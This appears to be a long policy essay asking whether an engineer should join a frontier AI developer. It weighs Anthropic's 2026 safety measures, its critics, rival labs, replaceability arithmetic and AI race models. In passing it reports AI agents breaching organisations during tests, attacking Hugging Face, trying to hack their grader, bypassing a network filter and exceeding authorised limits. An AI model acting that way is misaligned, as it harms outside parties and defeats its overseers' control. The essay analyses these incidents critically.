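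On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic was running the evaluations to find out how dangerous its models were, so work motivated by concern for safety caused the harm. The disclosure was embarrassing and may count in the company's favour, although the people affected outside Anthropic might have made the breaches public anyway.

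### Two essays and a stock-market listing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a software platform unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

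He proposed three steps. The first, which Anthropic took on its own, would give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like that of employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. The other two steps, coordination among developers in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, depended on other people.

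This step requires a company to give up some secrecy, and it is the only one that makes the others easier to verify. An earlier arrangement suggests how it may work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. An evaluator working only for the company's benefit would be unlikely to publish that finding. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate themselves.

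Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It can still give weight to safety because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to investors. However, it now has many shareholders who may sell if growth slows. Anthropic sacrificed nothing for safety by listing, but the listing did make some of its statements more trustworthy, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties.

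That bears on the training delay, which Amodei presented in his second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus listed safety measures among the risks because they could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches mocks the company for announcing the same fact twice, first as a risk and then as leadership. Still, the earlier statement is the best evidence that the delay is real, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed.

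The second essay described several other measures. Mathur gives details in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*: restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, fixes for more than 18,000 internal security issues, and the transfer of some senior technical leaders to safety projects along with the other staff. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

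| Measure | What it costs Anthropic | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy, and control over bad news | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks on the next model | The prospectus, but neither the original date nor the new one |
| 14-day wait before a new leading model helps with capabilities research | Two weeks of that help for each such model | Nothing so far |
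| Moving dozens of technical staff, and then more than 100 others, to safety and security | Their capabilities work | Little, unless evaluators report on it |
| Holding back general release of some new models | Sales | That a model is not on sale, but not when it could have been |

Lotz reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step towards a legal speed limit. The law he wants would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The voluntary wait also exempts work on safety, security and alignment once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. As the first section described, the same work can count as both safety and capabilities, and for now Anthropic decides how to classify it.

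The delay is more substantial. If METR is right about the pace, six weeks in late 2026 bring about as much progress on well-specified tasks as twelve weeks did a year earlier. But smaller-scale research continued, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that faking such a public commitment would probably provoke a whistleblower. A complete fabrication plausibly would, but employees might see no reason to report a delay that was real but convenient.

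The share price can't settle the matter either. It rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this may not be because investors expected the delay to cost little. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares.

Still, the delay is some evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Under the reported terms of the February policy, Anthropic didn't have to pause while rivals were so close. It delayed anyway, without an incident to force it, and ABC News reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would have to break a publicly announced schedule while its competitors moved ahead.

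### The critics and the replies

Samin's case is mostly about governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint some of the company's directors and is meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. Samin argues that outsiders can't tell how strong the trust is, because an important agreement with investors isn't public. He thinks the agreement might prevent the directors the trust appoints from dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic could answer this concern by publishing the agreement. Samin also says that people familiar with the leaders' thinking told him the written safety policy doesn't much affect the leaders' decisions. This claim deserves less weight than the one about the trust, because he doesn't identify those people.

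Samin makes a similar complaint about lobbying. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic opposed letting the state sue unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that the field was too young for the state to prescribe good practice and that the bill should punish actual harm instead. By Samin's count, Anthropic got five of the nine amendments it asked for in full and three in part, yet it never formally supported the bill. It did eventually send the governor a mildly favourable letter, and Samin accepts that nearly all the other frontier developers behaved worse.

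Amodei's position in November 2026 was much closer to what the critics had wanted. He called for mandatory testing, for regulators who could block training as well as release, and for federal rules that leave states free to go further. But in October, Politico had reported that Anthropic had been promoting a weaker draft bill in Congress, so it is hard to call this a clean change of mind. Under that draft, as Tech Trenches summarises it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said that the company would revise the language on state rules. Amodei names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit in his November essay, so it is too early to know which version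 the company will use its influence to support.

Samin's most interesting argument is that Anthropic's leaders kept moving towards what OpenAI was already doing. If they were simply learning as they went, he would expect some of their revisions to make the company more cautious and others less. He asked employees whether the leaders would keep a promise if the alternative was falling behind. A few months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it need not pause unless it has a significant lead, which is close to the answer he feared. The autumn measures go the other way, and his theory didn't predict them. But they are smaller than the pledge they partly replace, and Anthropic can reverse most of them without asking anyone.

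Amodei answers these critics by pointing to Anthropic's record. He admits to many mistakes but says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. An employee who joined in 2021, replying to criticism similar to Samin's, thought many of its factual claims were wrong and promised to resign if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. RogerDearnaley considers the delay only one of several sacrifices, and sees nothing inconsistent in asking for a general slowdown while declining to stop alone. This last point is right, as the engineer's ranking of outcomes showed, but it only answers a charge of hypocrisy and doesn't show that Anthropic is careful enough.

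Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. At other times it doesn't, and occasionally circumstances that outsiders can't see limit its choices. His deeper disagreement is over whether competent, fairly cautious engineering can make the risk very small, as Amodei's strategy requires. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards handle most of the dangers of today's systems, but he objects that Amodei asserts the same about future ones without arguing for it. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can raise other developers' standards to some extent without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic could set a good example from second place and accelerate the field less.

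These criticisms weaken premise 3 less than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz's complaint is compatible with the premise, as the first section explained, and Samin calls the other frontier developers "even worse". Both could accept that the engineer has chosen the least harmful employer available and still object to her making it stronger.

### How far the rivals differ

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's summer ratings gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. The differences at the top are small and depend on the category. For example, the institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers.

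These scores mostly measure commitments, governance and openness. As eWeek points out, they don't certify how safely any model performs in use. A company can gain marks for publishing a good policy before anyone knows whether it will follow that policy under pressure. The index came out in early July, before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins and before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't reflect the year's worst incidents or the measures that followed.

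A developer can be ahead of the others and still get worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. All four had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Yet the Pentagon had recently banned Anthropic's products after a disagreement over AI safety. The military record therefore counts both for and against Anthropic, since refusing such a large customer is costly.

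Rankings can change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Someone who joined xAI in December because it ranked above Meta would no longer have had that reason by July.

OpenAI changed its conduct too. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it also paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government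 websites. Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI paused work after frightening incidents, and Anthropic stopped some work in August after its own break-ins, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Amodei says no such incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, but it would be too simple to say that OpenAI stopped because it had to and Anthropic because it chose to. A careful company would shelve a flagship model that exceeded its authority, as OpenAI did. That decision may have set OpenAI back more than the six-week delay set Anthropic back, although GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November.

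The gap has also narrowed on public concern and outside access. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal. By the end of November, OpenAI was making its own proposals for shared limits on all developers. Such statements are easy to make, but the promise to admit evaluators is worth more if OpenAI keeps it and lets them publish.

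Anthropic can claim some credit for this, since its strategy is meant to make rivals more careful. But the better the strategy works, the less reason the engineer has to prefer Anthropic. In the earlier example, Anthropic's presence raised the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 67 per cent. Suppose its rivals improve until they would succeed 70 per cent of the time. With Anthropic in the race, the chance of a good outcome is now about 73 per cent. Everyone is safer, but Anthropic's presence adds only about three points. The benefit shrinks by the same amount if the rivals' chance of success stays at 60 per cent and Anthropic's falls to 70, but in that case everyone is in more danger.

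To decide whether to join, the engineer therefore needs to forecast how the developers will compare when the most dangerous systems arrive, which may be years after she signs. Based on the record to November 2026, she has fair grounds for expecting Anthropic to be somewhat more careful than OpenAI, and better grounds for preferring it to xAI. She has much less reason to expect that the difference will be large, or that any written promise will preserve it.

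## How much one more employee speeds up capabilities

If the developers differ as little as the public record suggests, the engineer can't rely much on her employer's good character and also has to consider what her own work would do. Premise 4 is that her work would reduce the danger more than hasten it. Some people considering capabilities jobs think they would barely hasten it, because the company has plenty of applicants and somebody else would do the same work if they turned the job down.

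### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) treats this as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant. Glover expected few readers to take it seriously, but he thought anyone who judges decisions mainly by the difference they make would find it very hard to rebut. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the essay, applies the argument to someone offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. According to the notes, Glover accepted that an act that changes nothing isn't wrong, but thought people often decide too quickly that their acts change nothing.

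A donor falls for what he called a size illusion if she sees that her money won't end a famine and concludes that it won't help anyone, although it might save a life. The engineer would make the same mistake if she inferred "I change nothing" from "I can't noticeably change the race". *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) makes this point about climate change, which will happen whatever one person does but can be more or less severe. Premise 2 is only that the race will go on without her, and it may still go on a little more slowly if she stays out.

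People also mistakenly treat a harm too small to notice as no harm. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who find a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one whole plate, each has stolen somebody's lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from each plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done one lunch's worth of harm, and called this the Principle of Divisibility.

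Neither point rebuts an engineer's claim that someone else would do exactly her work. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, shows how to check that claim. In his example, Sophie, a charity doctor, saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the job, a slightly less efficient doctor would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would raise emissions only by the amount she caused beyond what the person who would otherwise have had the job would have caused. MacAskill sees no reason to expect her to cause more, and thinks that someone who cared about the climate might cause less. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories for the Nazis less efficiently than anyone else would have.

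The comparison with Schindler doesn't help an engineer who intends to do her job well. A developer usually hires the applicant it expects to do the job best, so if she joins a capabilities team, she will probably speed up progress more than the next candidate would. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason for rejecting the replaceability argument. She could do the work badly, as Schindler did, but she would be deceiving her employer and probably wouldn't last long.

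MacAskill left out what happens to the person who doesn't get the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that this can't be ignored, because that person takes another job and displaces somebody there, who then displaces someone else, and so on. To work out what joining changes, the engineer adds her own work at the developer to the work that person does instead, then subtracts the work that person would have done at the developer and the work she would have done elsewhere.

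### An example in hours

In an invented example, a developer has 2,000 researchers, and its rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.4. Doubling the staff would then speed up progress by only about 32 per cent, because the company would have no more computing power than before and people would duplicate one another's work.

One additional researcher of average ability increases the staff by 1/2,000, which raises the pace of progress by about 0.4 × 1/2,000, or 0.02 per cent. After a year, the developer is about 1.75 hours ahead of where it would have been. If the next candidate would have done 80 per cent as well, hiring this researcher instead accounts for a fifth of that, about 21 minutes. An irreplaceable researcher ten times as productive as the average would put the developer about 17.5 hours ahead.

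The exponent matters about as much as the replacement. The table gives the minutes gained in a year from one researcher of average ability.

| Exponent | Nobody replaces her | Replacement half as good | Replacement 80% as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 53 | 26 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 105 | 53 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 210 | 105 | 42 |

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reached a similar figure in a different way. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by 1/6,000, or roughly 0.017 per cent. This is close to 0.02 per cent mostly by luck. The adviser counted everyone at an academic conference, including many people who work nowhere near the frontier, and so understated the effect of one employee at a frontier developer. But the adviser also overstated that effect by assuming no diminishing returns, so that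 one more person adds a full proportional share of progress. The same assumption applied to the 2,000 researchers in the example would give 0.05 per cent.

The adviser was defending a plan to work on capabilities for a while, learn a great deal and do better safety work later. The adviser also thought that speeding up AI slightly in those years did little harm to safety, and said that the argument didn't cover large funders or whole companies. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument has some merit but is wary of it, because people can use the same reasoning to excuse unethical acts. It suggests looking first for another employer where a person could learn the same things.

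### What happens if she says no

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job was typically near zero, because someone else would otherwise do the work, and used this as a partial defence of harmful careers. It withdrew that suggestion and apologised for it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A company may fail to fill a skilled post at the salary it is offering, and even if it succeeds, its second choice may be much worse than its first. The replaceability argument shows that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so a worker in a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm.

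The apology was partly to people whom the argument had discouraged from taking good jobs, since it can make good work look pointless as well as making bad work look harmless. If the engineer discounts her capabilities work by 80 per cent because somebody else would do it, she should discount her safety work too, unless she has a reason to think that safety staff are harder to replace. She may have one, since 80,000 Hours thinks the main safety roles are very hard to fill because they require skill, often years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. But it also believes that developers are short of talent generally, and if so, good capabilities researchers are hard to replace as well.

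The replaceability argument depends on a fixed number of posts, which a fast-growing company may not have. If the company hires everybody who meets its standard, accepting an offer adds one researcher and displaces nobody. Most labour markets fall between these two cases. One more willing worker pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire a little more and a few other workers go elsewhere. If employers respond to pay twice as strongly as workers do, total employment rises by two-thirds of a person. In the worked example, two-thirds of an average researcher speeds up capabilities by 70 minutes a year.

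The person she displaces may also join a rival. Suppose he is 80 per cent as productive as she is, and at the rival he displaces someone 80 per cent as productive as himself, who goes to a third developer and displaces someone who is again 80 per cent as productive. That last person, about half as productive as the engineer, leaves the industry. Each company gains a little by replacing one researcher with a better one. If the three are the same size, their gains add up to about 51 minutes, compared with 21 minutes at her employer alone. If the third company hires the newcomer without letting anyone go, the gains add up to the full 105 minutes, spread over the three companies.

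An engineer who trusts her employer more than its rivals should dislike this result, because by taking the job she may send a capable researcher to a company she trusts less. She would be pleased if he went instead to a nonprofit that tests models for danger. She usually can't find out where he would go, but she can learn something about whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone else. The 2015 post suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. A recruiter has reasons to call her indispensable, so she might learn more by asking how long the job has been open and whether the team has a fixed number of places.

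### Why an hour might matter

How much an hour or two a year matters depends on what it brings closer. Suppose that each extra year for safety research would cut one percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. An average researcher who brings progress forward by 1.75 hours a year then raises that chance by about two in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 16,000 deaths for each year of work. After allowing for a good replacement, the researcher brings progress forward by only 21 minutes, which still means 3,200 expected deaths.

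Like the exponent, the one percentage point is made up, and the true value of delay could be much larger, much smaller or even negative. 80,000 Hours mentions that slower progress now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later if computing power kept growing in the meantime. Still, 21 minutes is not trivial when multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do. The same arithmetic can justify safety work that is very unlikely to succeed, since a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe would more than make up for the 1.75 hours.

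A sceptic could object that developers don't release models an hour and three-quarters early. They plan in weeks, so nearly all the time an employee saves may have no effect on release dates. Kagan (2011) addresses this kind of case in *Do I Make a Difference?* with the example of buying a chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, so most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises and kills, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether she is the one has a 1-in-25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

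If a developer moves its releases only in steps of two weeks, an employee who saves 1.75 hours has about one chance in 192 of making a release two weeks earlier, and otherwise doesn't change the date. Her expected effect is still 1.75 hours.

Kagan warns against dividing the total result equally among everyone who contributed. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, crediting each with five lives would imply that the fifth should stay and help, even though she could have saved someone else. Equal division also fails in the labour example. Dividing a year's progress among 2,000 researchers gives each about 4.4 hours, but adding one average researcher changes the outcome by only 1.75 hours, because the others would have made much of her share without her.

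Calculating an average works only if the engineer doesn't know how close the trigger is. Kagan imagines a light over the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next sale will set off an order. While it is green, customers can buy without any effect. A developer's employees can sometimes tell whether their work is near a trigger. When Anthropic delayed pretraining to wait for security work, an engineer who finished preparing the training software a day early probably didn't change the starting date, but a security engineer who finished early might have.

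The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan hadn't shown that every collective harm has a trigger. Kagan himself describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which increases the current by too little for the victim to feel. Flipping all of them causes agony, but perhaps no single switch makes the pain worse, in which case the expected harm of flipping any one of them is zero. Kagan agreed that a case like this would need a separate argument. Nefsky's reply doesn't help the engineer much, though, because the catastrophe she fears does seem to have triggers. An hour could occasionally determine whether people find the flaw in a system before it escapes their control.

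### When models do much of the research

The labour example counts only human researchers, which was easier to defend before models wrote most of the code at the major AI companies. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, any estimate of this kind now goes out of date quickly. Whether the estimate should rise or fall depends on how people and models work together.

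If models do the same jobs as researchers, each person matters less. If the models contribute as much as another 2,000 staff, the engineer is one of 4,000, and her year of work brings progress forward by 53 minutes instead of 105. But if models multiply what each researcher can do, she is still one of 2,000 and still brings progress forward by 105 minutes. At the doubled pace, the company makes as much progress in that time as it did in 210 minutes a year earlier.

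Her work may also improve the models that do the next round of research. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and her 1.75 hours become 3.5. If each gain led to another just as large, the total would grow without limit, which is a simple version of the worry about recursive self-improvement. An engineer who builds training tasks for research agents is therefore likely to speed up capabilities more than an equally talented colleague working on a shopping assistant.

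Models also affect how easily an employee can be replaced. Two programmers of unequal skill may produce similar code when a model writes most of it, which would make the engineer easier to replace. But a researcher with good judgement about which experiments to run can now direct many agents at once, and a company that loses her may lose far more than one person's work. We can't tell which effect is larger from METR's estimate, because it covers the company as a whole. My guess would be no better than the engineer's, so she should probably consider the range from 21 minutes to 17.5 hours too narrow.

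### Safety work that also advances capabilities

An engineer can't always avoid these calculations by taking a safety job, because safety work can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

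80,000 Hours describes Paul Christiano, now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as a co-inventor of the technique. He defended the research in 2023, arguing in part that people could hardly study more difficult alignment problems before they had made simple methods work. Critics answer that the technique was a breakthrough for chatbot products, whose success brought in money for larger models.

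Settling the dispute would require knowing how soon somebody else would have developed the method, which is the replaceability question again. If others would have done so three months later, the inventors brought its effects forward by about three months, however much money chatbots went on to earn. That is still an enormous effect. At the rate in the labour example, 1,250 average researchers would have to work for a year to gain three months. Few safety researchers will invent anything so useful, but one who does can speed up capabilities far more than most people on a capabilities team.

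Test scores show a similar overlap. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single score that best summarised the differences between them. They checked how closely the results of various safety tests followed that score. Some well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement followed it closely, so a developer could report progress on them just by training a more capable model. Other safety tests followed it much less, and more capable models tended to score as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge.

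This is useful advice for choosing projects. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, capabilities teams will raise it anyway, and a safety researcher who works on it adds little. However, the study compared finished models, so it can't show that raising a safety score makes a model more capable. It found that more capable models often have higher safety scores, which is a weaker claim than critics of safety work sometimes make.

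Developers also need to make their models safe enough to sell. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour in tests. Anyone who helps fix such a fault makes the model safer but also helps the developer sell it, and those sales help pay for the next model.

Whether such a fix speeds up development depends on how the company decides when it is ready. If the date is fixed, extra safety work gives the company a safer model on the same day. If the company instead waits until it meets a fixed safety standard, extra work gets it there sooner, so much of the benefit is speed. Amodei's promise to extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied sounds like a fixed standard, so a security engineer who joined during the delay might have shortened it. That is probably still worthwhile if the standard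 is high, because the model would be well protected when training began. If the standard is low, she may mainly be helping the company start dangerous work earlier.

### Which jobs to take

80,000 Hours still advises some readers to work at frontier developers, and its guide distinguishes sharply between roles.

| Work | Advice | Main consideration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment, interpretability (studying how models work inside) and threat modelling | Can be among the best jobs for someone who suits them | Often reduces risk more than it speeds up progress |
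| Securing powerful systems | Probably good even at an irresponsible company | Makes theft harder |
| Policies for safe release, governance research | Often useful | A company may be shaping rules for itself and its competitors |
| Operations for a safety team | Often helpful | Supports colleagues who reduce risk |
| Making models more powerful | Avoid, unless one trusts the leadership a great deal | Leaves everyone less time for safety |
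| Sales, fundraising, communications and most other business roles | Avoid, with the same exception | Makes the company more successful |

The guide's rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect is faster progress towards transformative AI, as long as nobody knows how to build such systems safely. The guide calls this rule reasonable but not always decisive. Its view that work done after pretraining speeds up progress less is outdated. Since August 2024, developers have made large gains by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so that view doesn't justify an engineer's taking a job on a reinforcement learning team.

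Software engineers have often asked one essayist about these jobs, and the essayist always answers "No", even for safety roles. The essayist argues that most safety work inside developers makes further scaling easier or more respectable without addressing the hardest problems. On this view, companies can train towards even tests for dangerous capabilities, and can use a better understanding of how models work to make them more efficient. The essayist credits Anthropic and DeepMind with valuable research on interpretability and on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, but considers it too little and too late.

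The essay also argues that the excuse "better me than someone else" depends on three assumptions: that the engineer is no better at advancing capabilities than her replacement, that she will improve safety, and that she has no better way to help from outside. The first may well be false if the company chose her for her ability. Against the third, the essay argues that anyone good enough for a frontier developer could do high-quality research elsewhere, such as at METR or Redwood Research. This is a strong reply to people who say they need the job to learn, though it doesn't show that they would have equal access to the newest models.

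Readers of the essay argued about how much good a safety researcher would have to do. One thought it would be an incredible achievement for one person to raise a developer's chance of building aligned superintelligence from 20 to 20.01 per cent. Another supposed that nonprofit researchers had an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem, given time, and that the safety researcher's work left them less of it. He calculated that she would do net harm if she lowered their chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points.

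His figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. Raising the developer's chance helps only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail, while lowering the nonprofits' chance hurts in the 80 per cent of cases where the developer fails, so a loss to the nonprofits' chance counts four times as much as an equal gain to the developer's. If the two chances were swapped, the ratio would reverse, and she could lower the nonprofits' chance by up to 0.04 points before doing net harm. But an outside solution is useful only if the companies adopt it, and another reader doubted they could do this without their own alignment researchers. The essayist's side replied that capabilities staff could follow a good enough manual.

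Someone who says "always 'No'" to a safety researcher therefore needs a stronger argument than that her work has side effects. If she has one-tenth of an average capabilities researcher's effect on speed, she brings progress forward by about 10 minutes a year, and a fairly small contribution to safety would outweigh that. The advice makes sense if safety work at developers hardly ever helps, or if it often lets the company sell products it otherwise couldn't. Both claims are plausible about some projects, but the essayist praises research done at Anthropic and DeepMind, which makes it hard to believe them about all projects.

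The two sources of advice agree much more about capabilities jobs. 80,000 Hours would make an exception for a company whose leaders and structures one trusts enough to feel "awesome" about its being a force for good, but the record to November 2026 hardly supports that much confidence in any developer. 80,000 Hours also reports that companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles during hiring. An engineer who believes only a safety job would be justified should decide before the interviews whether she would turn down any other role.

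## What a careful developer's speed does to the race

An average researcher who puts her developer an hour or two ahead each year does good if that developer ought to be ahead, and harm if the whole race ought to be slower. If she trusts her employer more than its rivals, she may welcome the gain, because it makes careful people slightly more likely to build the most dangerous systems first. But it also means that those systems are built sooner. For a capabilities job, premise 4 therefore depends on which effect is larger and on how the rivals respond.

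### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

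The teams also care who wins, and the model represents how much with a number called enmity. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The three researchers worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would gain by changing on its own.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability can vary by twice as much as safety.

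| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If enmity is 0.5 and capability can vary five times as much as safety, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

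The effect of information surprised them more. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader has to cut safety until the second team could no longer gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake. At full enmity, the leader's safety level ends up equal to its lead. A team ahead by 0.3 takes 30 per cent of the possible precautions and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the runner-up closes the gap to 0.1, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

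The frontier developers' situation resembles this last case, since they publish test scores and the scores are close. So a careful developer that catches up with a reckless leader without passing it may make the leader more reckless. If the careful developer is already in front, pulling further ahead gives it room to be safer. But the model can't show which developer should win, because every team in it has the same motives.

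Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives rough numbers for a more detailed model of the race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took his main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two would take almost 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance. A rule that made all three companies choose the pace best for them jointly would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. As in the older model, the companies are all alike, so a third developer adds the harms of more competition and none of the benefits its founders might have hoped for.

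The finding that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous depends on each team choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At levels in between, both racing and restraint are stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Being able to see a rival break restraint can therefore help to prevent a race.

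### Two developers

A smaller model is enough to show what the engineer's bet involves. Developer A is careful and developer B less so. Let w be the chance that A gets there first, r_A the chance of catastrophe if A does, and r_B the chance if B does. The total risk is

w × r_A + (1 − w) × r_B.

Suppose r_A is 0.10, r_B is 0.15 and w is 0.4. The total risk is then 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. If A pushes hard enough to raise w to 0.5, the risk falls by 0.005 to 0.125.

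Suppose also that each extra year before anybody gets there would lower both r_A and r_B by 0.02, because researchers would understand the systems better. If A's push shortens that time by three months, both risks rise by 0.005, which cancels the saving. The push would do net harm if it shortened the time by more than three months, and some good if by less.

B may also speed up in response. If that brings w back to 0.4, A has gained nothing, the three months are still lost, and the total risk is 0.135. If B's response also brings the date further forward, the result is even worse.

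The months that a ten-point rise in w can pay for vary a great deal with the other two numbers.

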